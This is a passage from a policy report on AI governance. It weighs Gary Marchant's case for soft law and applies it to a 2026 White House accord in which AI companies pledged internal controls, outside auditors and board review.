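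Gutierrez and Marchant predicted in 2021 that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) treats the soft-law years more as a phase, the era of "AI ethics". The European Union has since passed a binding AI Act, so the prediction has held up better in some places than in others, but soft law has kept growing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a 2024 dataset, which Marchant helped build, of more than 1,400 AI standards from just four standards bodies. It criticizes these efforts for overlapping and competing, a problem Marchant and Wallach had designed their committee to prevent.

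The best recent comparison is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers 101 laws, codes and other instruments and calls soft law "the hardest working tier". Only 32 of the recommendations in those instruments came from a body that could enforce them. Hard law was also limited, since only six of the 101 instruments were detailed regulations that put a statute into practice. These figures suggest that enforcement is still uncommon, but they can't show whether it has improved, because they count individual provisions and instruments while the 2021 study counted whole programmes.

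### Rules for the willing

The main objection to soft law, which Marchant himself raises, is that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" don't. He adds that companies can use a code to look responsible while changing nothing, that the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance, and that voluntary rules reassure the public less than government regulation.

He replies that others can enforce soft law. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he gives the example of stem-cell research, where scientists who want to publish in a top journal must show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and funders can withhold grants. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a firm that publicly promises to follow a code and then violates it. In an injury lawsuit, a court can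 treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. Soft law can also become regulation once people have seen what works.

This is a good reply for stem cells, because scientists need to publish to have a career, but an AI company can release a product without a journal's permission. The threat of action by the trade commission may even encourage firms to promise less, since a vague promise is hard to break. The commission and the courts are also parts of the state, so some of the strongest enforcement Marchant describes depends on existing hard law.

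Marchant concedes part of this. He says guidelines work better when every company gains by following them, as when a standard makes products work together. It is harder, he says, to get AI companies to follow rules that cut their profits, such as a rule against manipulating people. *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) proposes a revised approach. An article of the same name for the OECD's AI website describes the additions as incentives and implementation mechanisms, which about 70% of the programmes the two had counted did not publicly mention.

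### The White House accord

A large test of soft law began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and form a committee of board members to review the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later, which is the hardening that Marchant describes.

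The accord came together quickly. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, the idea arose at a state dinner the week before, in a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. No statute could have gone from idea to signature in a week. But the accord was one page long, with no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos had attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

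Under deadlines announced on 3 December, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, the companies must announce how they will introduce controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

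Marchant's research found that soft law works better when it has credible indirect enforcement and people see it as legitimate. The accord has the beginnings of indirect enforcement. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, and the trade commission could in principle act on a broken promise. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to "aim" for a meeting. The accord is weaker on legitimacy, because the companies helped to write their own rules and some had already taken or promised similar steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the Internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

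Nothing links the accord to the centre, though in 2019 Marchant had suggested that company directors form committees to check compliance with AI codes. The accord fits the Prevail Project's claim less well because the response, though fast, came from a president and a handful of executives at a White House lunch rather than from the bottom up.

### Garreau's warning signs in 2026

Garreau's book ended its account of Prevail with a list of early warning signs, and AI in 2026 is an obvious case to apply them to. The comparison here is this report's, as Garreau does not seem to have made one himself.

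Signs that technology is slowing down are hard to find. Rugaber and colleagues report that top technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been among the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. People rarely call for a slowdown in a technology that has already stalled, though neither the spending nor his position measures progress directly or tests Moore's Law.

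Another sign was that researchers would give up dangerous work or refuse certain sponsors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for something like this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). If enough people left to slow the work down, that would count for Prevail. The companies have also shown some restraint. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. But the race between developers, which Pascal blamed for unsafe decisions, discourages such restraint.

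Garreau also looked for worldwide agreement to slow or stop some enhancement technologies. AI is only partly an enhancement technology, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, are far from such an agreement. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China "because we're leading".

The clearest resistance came from ordinary Americans. Rugaber and colleagues describe grassroots opposition to data centres in communities across the country, with supporters in both parties. This is much the kind of local action Garreau had hoped for, and it has won at least some promises. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. But the sign Garreau looked for was resistance with a real effect worldwide, and he did not count restrictions that only move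 a technology elsewhere. Trump predicted that data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations" if the opposition continued.
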